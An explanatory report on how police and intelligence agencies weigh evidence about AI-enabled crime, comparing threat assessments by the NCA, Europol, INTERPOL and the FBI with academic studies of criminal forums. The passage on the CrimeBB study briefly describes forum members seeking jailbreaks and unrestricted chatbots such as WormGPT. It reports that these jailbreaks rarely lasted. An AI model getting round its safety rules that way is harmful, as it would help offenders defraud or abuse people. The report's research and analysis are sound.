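# Evidence thresholds in government and police assessments of AI-enabled crime

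## What threat assessments are and what they claim about AI

A threat assessment is a report in which a police or intelligence agency judges which crimes or offenders pose the greatest danger now and in the near future. Governments use these reports to decide where to send money and officers and what new laws to make, often before courts or statisticians have finished counting those crimes. The main assessments of 2025 and 2026 all discuss artificial intelligence. The agencies write that criminals use it to fake identities, produce abuse images, translate scam scripts and improve malicious software.

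Some of those statements rest on a court case, some on a survey, and some on an analyst's sense of what is likely to happen. Each reflects an evidence threshold, which is the kind and amount of evidence somebody requires before publishing a claim or acting on it. Meeting a high threshold takes time, during which people may lose their savings, but a low threshold can send a fraud squad after a problem that barely exists.

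### Who writes them, and for whom

The National Crime Agency, Britain's lead agency against organised crime, publishes an assessment every year. The *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) draws on intelligence collected during 2025 and contributions from police forces, the intelligence services, government departments, universities, charities, banks and technology companies. It concentrates on what changed during the year rather than describing all organised crime from scratch. According to techUK, a trade body for technology firms, the assessment shapes operational and strategic decisions at the highest levels.

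The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on computer security, covers a narrower subject, the threat to computer systems and networks. Its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC wrote it to inform policy, and also for businesses and public bodies that have to defend their own networks.

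INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces exchange information, relies on information from its members. For the *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), it sent a questionnaire to 49 African countries and received 36 replies. The response rate was 94% in West Africa and 56% in East Africa. Staff then compared the answers with data from five private partners, including the security company Fortinet and the card network Mastercard. The report is intended for senior decision-makers in police forces, national cybersecurity agencies and regional bodies. Europol, the European Union's police agency, also issues a yearly report on internet crime. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) draws chiefly on intelligence from investigations Europol supported. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime writes comparable studies for governments, including several on scam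 compounds in South-East Asia.

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), by contrast, is mostly a tally of complaints that the public submits through the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It totals them by type of crime, age of victim and money lost, and assessors elsewhere use these totals. The FBI says staff also group related complaints into referrals for police forces, look for new methods, and alert banks in time to freeze a payment.

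### Recorded crime, surveys and the dark figure

Ordinary crime statistics count the offences that police have recorded. A victim survey asks a sample of people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told anyone. The United States has both, and Lauritsen and Lopez (2025) argue in *When Crime Statistics Diverge* that anyone assessing a change in crime should consult both. Crime that never reaches official records is called the "dark figure". The Office for Victims of Crime's *Crime & Victimization in the United States* (2017) uses the term for the hidden victimisations that surveys help researchers find.

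The dark figure for fraud is very large. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that the survey for England and Wales estimated 4.5 million frauds against individuals in the year to June 2026, while Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every thirteen frauds. The ONS also calls police records "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". For example, fraud reports from UK Finance, the banking trade body, rose by 79% in a year, mainly because its members had become more engaged in reporting.

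Surveys also miss some crime. The British one leaves out businesses and people in care homes, and it can't count fraud that the victim never noticed. Its response rate fell to 48% in the year to March 2026, though the Office for National Statistics found that this had little effect on the reliability of its estimates. A bigger problem for measuring AI-enabled crime is that official categories describe the type of offence and seldom the tool used. The offence types also lag behind changes in crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* notes that "other fraud" was the most common code for recorded fraud and computer crime in the 13 months to March 2025, with 25% of offences.

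A threat assessment combines such numbers with judgements about what offenders intend, what they can do and what they may do next. These judgements can differ from the trend in the numbers without contradicting it. For 2025, the National Crime Agency judged that the threat from fraud had not changed but that the harm had grown. The survey estimate available to it had risen by 7.6%, but the rise was not statistically significant, meaning that it could be due to chance in who was surveyed. Reported losses from investment fraud, however, had risen by 55% in the first half of the year. Analysts reached the two judgements by weighing these figures, not by applying a formula.

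### What the raw materials can bear

The smallest unit of evidence is a single case. It can prove that somebody used a method, but not how many other cases there are.

Seizures of drugs, servers or phones provide physical evidence of what criminals possessed, but a rising total may only mean that officers searched harder. The National Crime Agency relies on seizure figures for drugs, and border seizures of cannabis rose from 74.2 to 127 tonnes in a year. AI use cannot be measured by weight, and the nearest equivalent is a seized laptop with a voice-cloning program and the victim's name on it.

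A complaint records what a victim noticed and chose to report, and it rarely establishes what software the offender used. Banks file suspicious-activity reports, which the law requires when they suspect that a payment involves criminal money. Such a report shows that a bank found a transaction suspicious, but it does not establish that a crime took place, let alone that it involved AI.

Telemetry is data that a company's products collect automatically, such as detections of malicious software. It can reveal a wave of attacks across thousands of machines within hours, but it covers only that company's customers, and a detection does not usually show whether a person or a language model wrote the code. The last kind of evidence is expert judgement. An experienced investigator can connect pieces of information that do not appear together in any dataset, and can do so early, but cannot tell from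 those pieces alone whether they are typical.

### Five claims about one fraud

Statements about AI and crime come in five kinds, each requiring more evidence than the one before. A hypothetical fraud illustrates the differences. A man gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter, sobbing that she has been in an accident and needs £4,000 for a lawyer. He sends the money, but his daughter was at work all day and never called him.

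The modest claim that criminals have used AI in a particular way can be established with one good case. If a father reports a call from a scammer using a copy of his daughter's voice, his certainty that he heard her is not enough, since a stranger crying down a bad line can fool a frightened parent. Investigators need a trace of the tool, such as a recording that a forensic examiner can test, or a suspect's computer holding clips of the daughter's voice and the software that copied it. Many official statements about AI make this kind of claim. For example, the National Crime Agency reports that AI-generated documents have been used in attempts to get round identity checks.

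To claim that voice-cloning fraud is common, police need a count of cases and a total to compare it with. For the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics estimated 4.2 million frauds. In 79% of them the offender and victim had no contact, and in 39% of the remainder the first contact was a phone call, which means roughly 340,000 frauds began with a call. Suppose researchers test recordings from a random sample of 1,000 of these and find 30 cloned voices. That is 3%, or about 10,000 frauds a year. The same 10,000 are only about a quarter of one per cent of all fraud, so the choice of total partly determines how common voice cloning appears. The FBI's 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related" likewise need to be compared with the 1,008,597 it received in all. A list of 500 police cases could not replace the random sample, because nobody would know how many victims had not reported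 the fraud.

The claim "it is rising" needs comparable measurements at two or more times. If the next year's sample, drawn and tested in the same way, turns up 50 cloned voices, chance is an unlikely explanation; if it turns up 35, chance could easily explain the difference. If the researchers had counted reports instead, a newspaper campaign about cloned voices could have produced the whole increase. The National Crime Agency thinks it highly likely that awareness campaigns contributed to the growth in reports of sexual extortion of children for money. The choice of dates also matters. The British survey showed that fraud rose by 31% in the year to March 2025, by a statistically insignificant 7.6% in the year to September 2025, and by 11% in the year to June 2026. The National Assessment Centre (2026), the National Crime Agency's analytical arm, judged it "likely" that the fraud threat grew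 from 2023 to 2025, and that judgement applies only to those years.

*AI caused the rise.* Going from 3% to 5% of calls would mean nearly 7,000 more cloned-voice frauds a year, but not necessarily 7,000 more victims. The gangs may have switched to cloning from an older trick, such as a text message from a "new number", with the same number of parents losing the same amount of money. To show that AI caused an increase, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They might compare countries whose languages the cloning tools handled well with countries whose languages they handled badly, or compare how much money callers took with and without the software. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a leak of phone numbers.

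Official reports sometimes make causal claims in passing. The National Crime Agency notes that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, confirmed 312,030 reports of such material in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, with AI-generated imagery "contributing to this rise". That may well be right, but apart from the two totals, the agency gives only a number of AI videos for 2025. Without the AI share of reports in both years, a reader cannot tell whether AI accounts for most of the extra 20,300 reports or only a small part.

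*It will rise.* A forecast needs an account of the past and a reason to expect the causes to persist. Cloned-voice fraud could increase if cloning software gets cheaper, but it could fall if banks start to delay large first-time payments or families agree on a password. A forecast that can be checked later names a quantity, a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance of more than 25,000 cloned-voice frauds in the year to March 2028. Few published forecasts are this exact. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminal use of AI would increase by 2027 as AI spread through society, which gives a date and a probability but no quantity.

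Agencies do not wait to establish that a criminal use of AI is common before predicting that it will grow, and it would be odd to insist that they should. An analyst who knows that a tool works, costs little and suits an existing type of fraud has a decent reason to expect more of it before anyone has measured how often it is used. That reasoning supports a warning, but it is no substitute for measurement, so readers should not take "will increasingly" to mean that somebody has already established "is common".

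### Three meanings of "AI-enabled"

In its broadest sense, AI-enabled crime is any crime in which an offender uses an AI system for at least one step, however minor. The Leeds gang's crime would qualify even if the gang had used a chatbot only to look up what solicitors charge and then had a human actress make the call.

A more demanding sense requires that AI helped the offender, for example because the cloned voice fooled the father faster or let one caller try ten families in an afternoon. The evidence for this is a comparison with unaided offenders, which measures uplift, or how much more harm the same offender can do with AI than without it. In the strongest sense, the crime would not have happened without AI, perhaps because the caller speaks no English and knows nobody who does. Even then, the claim depends on a guess about what the caller would have done otherwise, since he might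 have defrauded someone nearer home.

A National Crime Agency case shows that AI can be present in a crime and help the offender without evidence that it increased the number of victims. Investigators found 204 Google Translate entries made by a man who had coerced children online, containing instructions he had translated from English into Russian and Polish. Google Translate is an AI system, and it clearly helped him coerce children who spoke those languages. But the translations don't show whether he would otherwise have abused fewer children or only different ones. The agency includes the case in its passage on AI but does not call it an AI crime.

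Published figures often don't make clear which sense is meant. INTERPOL (2026) describes AI as "linked to" more than half of cybercrime in Africa in a headline, but as "enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes in the first sentence below it. The FBI's label may be looser than any of the three senses. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, describes the complaints as being about schemes "referencing AI", which could include a fake fund that advertises an AI trading robot, even if the fraudsters never used an AI system.

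The distinction also helps reconcile two findings in the British assessment. The National Crime Agency names technological change, a category wider than AI, as the main driver of organised crime's growing reach, and finds AI most visible in child abuse imagery and fraud. Yet its table of individual threats shows no change in either of these in 2025, and increases only in drugs, illicit finance and organised immigration crime. The findings can both be true if offenders took up AI for crimes they were already committing.

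## The case for warning on the strength of intelligence

If nobody has measured how often criminals use AI, a police agency can either keep quiet or publish what its investigators have seen. Threat assessors hold that keeping quiet would be a failure of duty, because their job is to warn ministers, banks and police chiefs while there is still time to respond.

Investigators see things that surveys cannot capture. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest edition of its Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment, describes a gang of seven Latvians whom police arrested in October 2025. The gang ran at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many SIM cards, and offered criminals phone numbers registered to people from more than 80 countries. Customers used these numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts. A victim survey would have recorded the resulting frauds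 as thousands of unrelated incidents, because people who fall for a phishing message cannot describe the equipment that sent it. Victims often cannot detect the use of AI either. A woman who has spent weeks messaging a man she met online cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote his replies, but a detective might be able to tell by examining his laptop.

Criminal markets also change faster than official statistics can track. In June 2025 police in five countries acted against Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. A new marketplace, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. An annual survey could not have tracked that growth. Statisticians may never catch up with AI-enabled crime, because their offence categories seldom record whether AI was used. Europol calls the police's lag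 behind cybercrime the "velocity gap", a phrase it also uses when it argues for wider access to data.

The case for warning also depends on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of staying silent. Suppose a warning about cloned voices would cost banks £1 million in staff time and save their customers £20 million if the fraud is spreading. The warning is worth giving once the chance of that exceeds one in twenty, and an agency that waited for 95% certainty would let many people lose money. This reasoning justifies a warning, but not a statement that the fraud is spreading. It also weakens with every false alarm, because a bank that has spent the money for nothing three times will be slower to spend it again.

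### From a case file to a published sentence

Europol writes that fraudsters' voice chatbots are "increasingly deployed to pre-screen victims at industrial volume", leaving human operators to deal with the promising ones. It does not publish the case files behind this claim, so a hypothetical case has to show how such a finding comes about. Suppose a new informant tells a British detective that he has a friend who works in a fraud call centre, where software makes the first calls.

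The detective writes this up and grades it. Source grading means marking each piece of intelligence for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. British forces use the 3×5×2 scheme, set out in *Completing an intelligence report* by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Europol uses its own 4×4 scheme, laid down in the regulation that governs the agency (European Union, 2022).

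| | British police (3×5×2) | Europol (4×4) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 reliable; 2 untested; 3 not reliable | A no doubt about the source, or always reliable so far; B mostly reliable; C mostly unreliable; X impossible to assess |
| Information | A source knows it first-hand; B second-hand but corroborated; C second-hand; D no means of assessing it; E suspected false | 1 accuracy not in doubt; 2 source knows it first-hand, but the official does not; 3 second-hand but corroborated; 4 second-hand and impossible to corroborate |
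| Handling | P sharing permitted; C sharing permitted with conditions | No code in this scheme |

The informant has no track record with the police, so he is graded 2, and he is repeating what a friend told him, so his information is graded C. A month later officers raid the call centre and find the chatbot's call logs on a server. Because the officers have seen the logs themselves, that information is graded A. The informant's story can now rise from C to B. The College of Policing requires corroboration to come from a different original source, so if the friend had told the same story to a second informant, the grade would have stayed at C.

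When Britain passes the report to Europol, the informant's story becomes an X4 or, after the raid, an X3. The country that supplies intelligence grades it, and Europol cannot change the grade without that country's consent. If a report arrives ungraded and Europol and the supplying country cannot agree on a grade, Europol marks it X4. Europol must also grade public sources and its own analysis. These rules may change, because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) accompany a plan to repeal the current regulation.

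Weak material can therefore enter the system. *Europol*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, criticised the codes for including "dodgy data" while the agency was preparing its assessment for 2013 to 2017. But a doubtful report is more useful to an analyst if it is marked as doubtful. The more serious limitation is that each grade applies to a single item, so even an A1 would establish only that this call centre had a chatbot.

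Pooling reports is meant to help analysts judge whether a single case is a one-off. The College of Policing's *Evaluation* advises that a series of reports about similar events, such as several fires at particular locations, may need deeper analysis to see whether they form a pattern. Suppose a British case involves a chatbot, and Europol's analysts find that Spanish and Polish investigators have seized similar ones. The British case then looks less like a one-off, provided that the three reports do not go back to a single seller or rumour.

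The analysts next sort the material under indicators, which are set questions about each kind of crime. For internet crime, Europol's indicators cover offenders and their networks, criminal processes, infrastructure, financial transactions and the effect on society. The chatbots would come under criminal processes. Europol does not list the individual indicators in its appendix or give a rule for combining them.

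Specialists then add what they know, which might be that the software has become cheap or that the seized version barely worked. At Europol, these specialists come from the European Cybercrime Centre, which also supports the investigations that supply the case files. They know the cases well, but some of them will be judging the importance of their own unit's work.

Assessments lose detail in drafting. The fraud chapter might summarise three seizures as "increasingly deployed". The closest equivalent in Europol's introduction, which covers the whole subject, is "automated processes enhancing the speed and scale of victimisation". A minister who reads only the introduction cannot tell how many seizures lie behind that phrase.

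Police have to remove some details from intelligence before anyone outside the police can read it. The College of Policing tells staff to remove whatever could identify a source or a sensitive police method, and the force that collected the intelligence can require others to consult it first. Under one of the college's conditions, police may act covertly on a report but may not rely on it alone as evidence or to support an arrest. Public assessments can therefore rest on material that would never reach a court. Secrecy is a good reason to leave out the informant and the town, but a much weaker reason to leave out the number of investigations, which would rarely identify anybody.

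### What choosing major investigations does to a trend

Europol explains in the appendix to its 2026 assessment that the core data were criminal intelligence, supplied by member states and partner countries, from major investigations it supported in 2025. Staff added their own expertise, internal and external reports, and open sources, including publications by security companies. Most of the data are qualitative, so they describe how offenders worked rather than how many worked that way.

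These investigations are far from a random sample of crime. Europol's executive director writes in the foreword to the *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) that the agency takes part in "the most complex and ambitious criminal investigations" in Europe. Such investigations are likely to over-represent gangs that use new technology to reach victims in several countries.

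A made-up example shows how far this can distort a trend. Of 1,000 fraud gangs, 50 use AI. Europol supports investigations into 10 of those 50 (one in five) and 38 of the other 950 (one in twenty-five). AI then appears in 21% of its fraud cases, although only 5% of gangs use it. The following year the same 50 gangs use AI, but police have made AI-enabled fraud a priority and investigate 20 of them, along with 38 of the others. AI now appears in 34% of cases. Although every file is accurate, an analyst reading them would see a steep rise in AI use when there had been none.

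The bias can also hide growth in AI use. If AI spread mainly among small local fraudsters whose cases never reach Europol, the files could show no change while use was rising sharply. Europol knows its view is uneven. On live-streamed child abuse, it writes that intelligence points to many victims in regions where such cases remain "under-detected".

Timing is a further problem, because police often open a case long before Europol writes about it. Files from 2025 may describe what criminals were doing in 2024 or earlier. The choice of cases also depends partly on previous assessments. Europol's four-yearly assessment directly informs the EU's programme of joint police operations, and those operations lead to investigations that supply data for later assessments. If an early assessment names AI as a danger, officers will look harder for AI-enabled crime and probably find more of it.

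Case files can still establish that a method is new to the police or that it has appeared in several countries. To support a claim that the method's use is growing, Europol would need to publish at least how many cases it examined each year, how it chose them and how many it found to involve AI.

### The wider European assessment

Europol describes its method more fully in the four-yearly assessment, which covers all organised crime. It used data it already held, data others sent in, and open sources. Member states filled in questionnaires about criminal networks and types of crime, and Europol encouraged them to consult authorities outside the police. It also invited private companies to contribute for the first time. Because every state answered the same questions, this evidence is broader than a year's major investigations, but each answer still depends on what that country's authorities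 had noticed.

The annex lists threat indicators, which affect how high a crime ranks, and descriptive indicators, which only help analysts describe it. "Innovation and new technologies" is descriptive, and so is the number of networks active in a type of crime. AI can therefore push a crime up the ranking only indirectly, for instance if criminals' tools become more sophisticated. It can also affect the forecast, since Europol ranks crimes by their current threat, their expected evolution and their impact. A crime could thus become an EU priority partly because analysts expect AI to make it worse. The annex contains no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much the forecast mattered.

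Europol distinguishes between current and future uses of AI in places. It describes AI as already helping fraudsters manipulate victims and as a means of producing child abuse images. For migrant smuggling and the trafficking of drugs, firearms and waste, it describes relevant uses of AI as "on the horizon".

The 2025 edition is harder to compare with the 2021 edition because Europol agreed new requirements for it in June 2023 and a revised method that November. A difference between the two may reflect a change in crime or in the questions asked.

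Member states could comment on the draft and propose amendments, which was a check on whether Europol had understood their contributions. Staff then reviewed it for consistency, completeness, clarity and compliance, but a draft could meet all four criteria and still overstate how common something is.

Seven academics, among them the criminologists Michael Levi and Letizia Paoli, wrote a reflection at the end of the assessment. They praise its standardised data collection and openness to research, but say that more peer-reviewed work and established theory would improve it. They also call "clear and consistent definitions" essential. This matters especially for AI, because one police force might count any crime that used the technology and another only crimes that depended on it. The academics had advised Europol on the assessment and supplied research for it, so their review does not replace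 an outside audit.

### How the British agencies reach their judgements

The National Crime Agency says less about its method than Europol does in that annex. It names its contributors, gives its collection dates and defines its probability words in a table. Its explanations of individual threats show its reasoning, which is based largely on offenders' intentions, capabilities and opportunities.

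For cybercrime in 2025, the agency found that intentions had stayed the same and that opportunities had grown as society came to depend more on the internet. It also judged that offenders' overall capabilities "did not increase", though it writes in the same document that AI tools are giving people with little technical skill the means to offend. If AI had made cybercriminals much more capable in 2025, the agency's judgement of overall capabilities should have reflected this. Presumably the effect was still too small, or too confined to beginners, to change that judgement.

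Intelligence judgements can reduce alarm as well as raise it. Police in England and Wales recorded 104,266 child sexual abuse offences in the year to September 2025, 3% more than the year before. The agency nevertheless reported no substantial change in the threat, because it thought it highly likely that the motives behind the offending were much the same.

However, the agency's way of collecting material may favour novelty. techUK's *The National Strategic Assessment* announces a discussion at which the agency hoped to learn about emerging trends and future risks from technology firms. A company asked about emerging trends will describe a new kind of deepfake (a fabricated video or recording of a real person) and has little reason to mention an old method that criminals have abandoned.

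The National Assessment Centre combined open sources with its own intelligence when it wrote its fraud assessment for the government's 2026 fraud strategy. The assessment gives references in the text, so readers can trace a claim at least to its immediate source. For the judgement that the fraud threat had probably grown since 2023, that source is an earlier document by the National Crime Agency, the Centre's parent body.

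The first Report Fraud Annual Assessment from the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, draws instead on what victims reported in the financial year 2025-26. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports, up from 193 the year before, and losses in such reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share, often with a fake video of a celebrity recommending the scheme.

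These figures show what victims thought had happened. One invested after seeing such a video and only later found warnings that suggested AI had generated it. The force writes only that victims "believe" criminals cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks. The reporting service also changed during the year. According to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. The new service, or more news coverage of deepfakes, could have encouraged people to mention AI. Mentions of AI rose fivefold, but its use may not have risen by the same amount. The reports are still enough to justify telling the public to distrust celebrity investment videos.

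### A case where intelligence was enough

In November 2024 police arrested a Danish man on suspicion of using AI to produce sexual images of children and selling access to them online. Europol describes a subscription business with customers in 29 countries. About 1,500 people belonged to its private community, where they exchanged advice on using the technology effectively and avoiding detection.

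Police went from one suspect to many by tracing the customers. Jacobs (2025) recounts in *Operation Cumberland* that Danish investigators identified subscribers and alerted the authorities in each country. Australian officers obtained search warrants, allegedly found abuse material on electronic devices and charged two men. The Australian Federal Police (2025) do not believe that the two knew each other, which suggests that the service connected them. According to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*, police in Bosnia and Herzegovina arrested a man in Banja Luka after receiving information from Europol.

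Most of the arrests took place on 26 February 2025. Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material* gives Europol's totals as 273 suspects identified, 25 arrests and 33 house searches. Accounts differ slightly on the number of countries involved, with Europol counting 19 participating countries and the New Zealand Police (2025) reporting arrests across 21.

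The evidence that the business existed is strong, although an arrest does not prove a suspect's guilt. Police had a suspected producer and paying customers, and the same leads led to searches in several countries. Together these establish that somebody was selling AI-generated abuse images and that the buyers had formed an organised community. No survey would have found this, because buyers do not confess to interviewers and wholly synthetic images may have no victim to report them.

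Governments can make some decisions knowing only that a crime exists and does harm. A parliament deciding whether to outlaw AI-generated child abuse images, for example, does not need to know how many services supply them. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports Europol's complaint that missing national laws had made the investigation "exceptionally challenging". Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, adds that artificial images make it harder for the authorities to identify real victims.

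A police chief deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know how common the crime is, and the Danish case doesn't show that. The 1,500 members all belonged to one service that police managed to find. The case doesn't show a trend either, because the New Zealand Police call it the first operation of its kind, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. Yet in the same passage as the case, Europol writes that easy access to AI tools has "multiplied the volume" of abuse material online. That is a claim about both quantity and cause, but Europol gives no figure there for how much of the material was AI-generated.

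## The case for measuring before claiming a trend

Many criminologists hold that an agency should describe the cases it has seen but not claim a trend until it has comparable figures from before and after AI came into use. They accept that the case files are accurate, but not that they represent crime as a whole, because police choose which cases to open.

The proposed alternative is ordinary social science. Researchers define a population, such as everyone who posts on a set of hacking forums, and draw a sample by a rule that ignores how interesting a case is. They publish the rule so that others can repeat the work a year later or find mistakes in it. They also compare what offenders do with AI to what they did before they had it.

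Measuring uplift, or how much AI helps a criminal compared with the tools already available, can change how assessors interpret a case. In 2021 a fraudster who wanted a fake bank login page could download one from a forum, so a chatbot that makes him one today may save him only ten minutes.

### What cybercriminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas applied most of this method to AI in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, which they released in March 2026 and have since extended. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, which goes back over 15 years. Other academics can apply for access to the same posts, whereas nobody outside law enforcement can check Europol's case files.

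The researchers searched for a list of words, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt", "model" and "AI" in capitals, and kept the whole of any discussion thread that contained one. This gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895. Not all of these are about AI, since a word like "model" also appears in threads about phones and cars.

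A topic model, software that groups texts by meaning, sorted the threads into 122 topics. Only 11 concerned AI, and the researchers never found more than 100 threads a month in them. But when they tested the software on six boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic, so the monthly figure is probably too low.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", programming by telling an AI in plain words what the program should do. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

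How Hughes and colleagues chose threads affected what they saw. The threads picked by the language model were longer and more plainly about AI, but the researchers write that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they left out uses that were far more common. A police analyst who searches a case database for "AI" runs the same risk.

The researchers found little change in hacking up to the end of 2025. Many forum members asked for free access to WormGPT and similar chatbots, which sellers advertise as having no safety rules, but hardly anyone reported making anything useful with them. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions. Skilled programmers used AI to save time on routine code, often in their day jobs, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no credible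 account of anyone using AI to find a new security flaw, and almost no discussion of using it to run ransomware, networks of hijacked computers, or attacks that knock websites offline.

Forum members did adopt AI in trades that were already automated and earned very little per attempt. They used it to generate hundreds of blogs that would rank higher on Google and earn advertising money, and to make social media bots behave more like people. Romance fraudsters used AI to chat with more victims at once, to make a few conversations more convincing, and to get fake accounts past identity checks. One described answering victims in a cloned voice and, when pressed, appearing on a video call with a false face. Others complained that they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots instead.

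Members were interested in deepfake fraud against companies, but mostly shared news stories about it. The researchers suspect that the fraud is the work of more professional groups. They did find a harassment business, in which a seller in 2023 was offering fake nude images of real women for a dollar each.

They also found that AI companies' safeguards were having some effect. After late 2024, forum members struggled to find jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) that worked for more than a week. A determined offender could still find one, but it was unlikely to last long enough to support a business.

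Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, and one person can buy the equivalent of a gang. In "Vibercrime", offenders use coding assistants but the trade stays organised much as before. Skilled people get more done, and beginners sell fragile software they don't understand. The researchers found traces of both, in less dramatic forms than the names suggest. Describing the extremes made it clearer what to look for. The first future would need people selling such agents, for example, and the researchers found no market for AI services that set up servers or manage attacks.

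### Seven months later

The original data stop shortly before a new generation of coding tools became popular. When the researchers extended the study to 10 July 2026, they found that large numbers of forum members had started programming with Anthropic's Claude since January, just as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Many people announced finished software, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. AI use had changed within months, but Hughes and colleagues still saw no sign that it had transformed the hacking side of cybercrime.

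The extension is weaker than the original study because the language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, which is the kind of sample they had warned about. A separate keyword count shows a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026, so AI coding probably is spreading. How it compares with other criminal uses of AI is much less certain.

Even the extended data predate the strongest models now available to the public, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The study also excludes organised crime groups and states by design, and it doesn't cover invitation-only forums or private messages. Europol's evidence comes largely from major investigations of organised groups, so the study and Europol could both be right about the offenders they examined.

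Academics can omit such limits when they summarize research as easily as police agencies can. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, refers to cybercriminals in general, although the study covers people who post on forums. The university reports that the findings passed peer review, but the headline looks less accurate now, given what the researchers later found about Claude.

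### Eight mentions at the end of the chain

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) examined fraud on a single forum, Dread, which works much like Reddit but is on the dark web. The researchers started with its main fraud community, followed references to others, and ended up with nine. These held 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 expressions related to AI.

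| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

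Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI fall in the last two stages, where fraudsters take the money and hide it. This is limited evidence that AI has not reached those stages, because each is represented by one small community and together they hold less than 5% of the material. If their members had mentioned AI as often as those in the three middle stages, there would have been about 25 mentions. Eight is well below that, but a single active thread about chatbots could have made up the difference.

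Mentions of AI also started late. The first under execution dates from May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first under extraction from February 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues offer three explanations for why there are so few: AI may be of little use at these stages, it may be arriving late, or fraudsters may not discuss this part of the work where others can read it. They accept that they cannot tell from their data which is right.

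Across all six stages, mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to about 29 a month afterwards. This rise is a shaky measure of a trend in crime. Most of the expressions counted are product names, and many of those products did not exist in 2018, so the count was bound to rise. Total activity in the nine communities also ranged from about 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month, and the researchers did not adjust the monthly rates for it. The share of each month's posts that mentioned AI would have been a better measure.

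Both forum studies found that criminals discuss AI much more than they report succeeding with it, and that they talk about purpose-built tools such as WormGPT more than they use them. On Dread, 62% of the mentions of AI come from the hacking community, but Hughes and colleagues found the most practical use in fraud and other money-making schemes, and the least in hacking.

The difference probably comes from method. Sundriyal and colleagues counted posts that contained certain words, and hackers like to talk about new software. Hughes and colleagues read the threads to find out what people had managed to do. Their study is therefore the better guide to actual use, although it depends more on the judgement of two readers. The word lists also differed. The Dread list leaves out the bare term "AI", so it would have missed a post in which a fraudster wrote that "an AI" had drafted his emails.

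Neither study measured victims or losses from crime, so their results cannot show that AI-enabled fraud is rare or that it isn't rising. They do cast doubt on a common official claim, made by the National Crime Agency, that AI tools are giving people with little technical skill the means to offend. The beginners in the CrimeBB threads mostly failed to get anything useful out of these tools, even in 2026. The agency may have cases that show otherwise. If so, publishing a few would help settle the matter.

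### Gangs that don't need the help

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment, are largely missing from both studies. In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that these gangs change their methods when their income falls, and seldom because a new technology has appeared. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s with malware techniques that were nearly a decade old. By then gangs had changed how they did business, moving from individuals to organisations that could pay more, dividing the work among specialists, and starting to collect payment in cryptocurrency.

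On this view, it is useful to ask what limits a gang and whether AI removes that limit. Lyne and MacColl think gangs are not limited by a shortage of victims. When the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, it obtained data on more than a thousand victims at once and seems to have struggled to manage them all. An AI that finds more flaws would therefore not bring in many more ransoms by itself. Reading stolen data is an obstacle, because gangs take entire databases and may not know enough English to search them. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to search stolen files for material to use in its negotiations.

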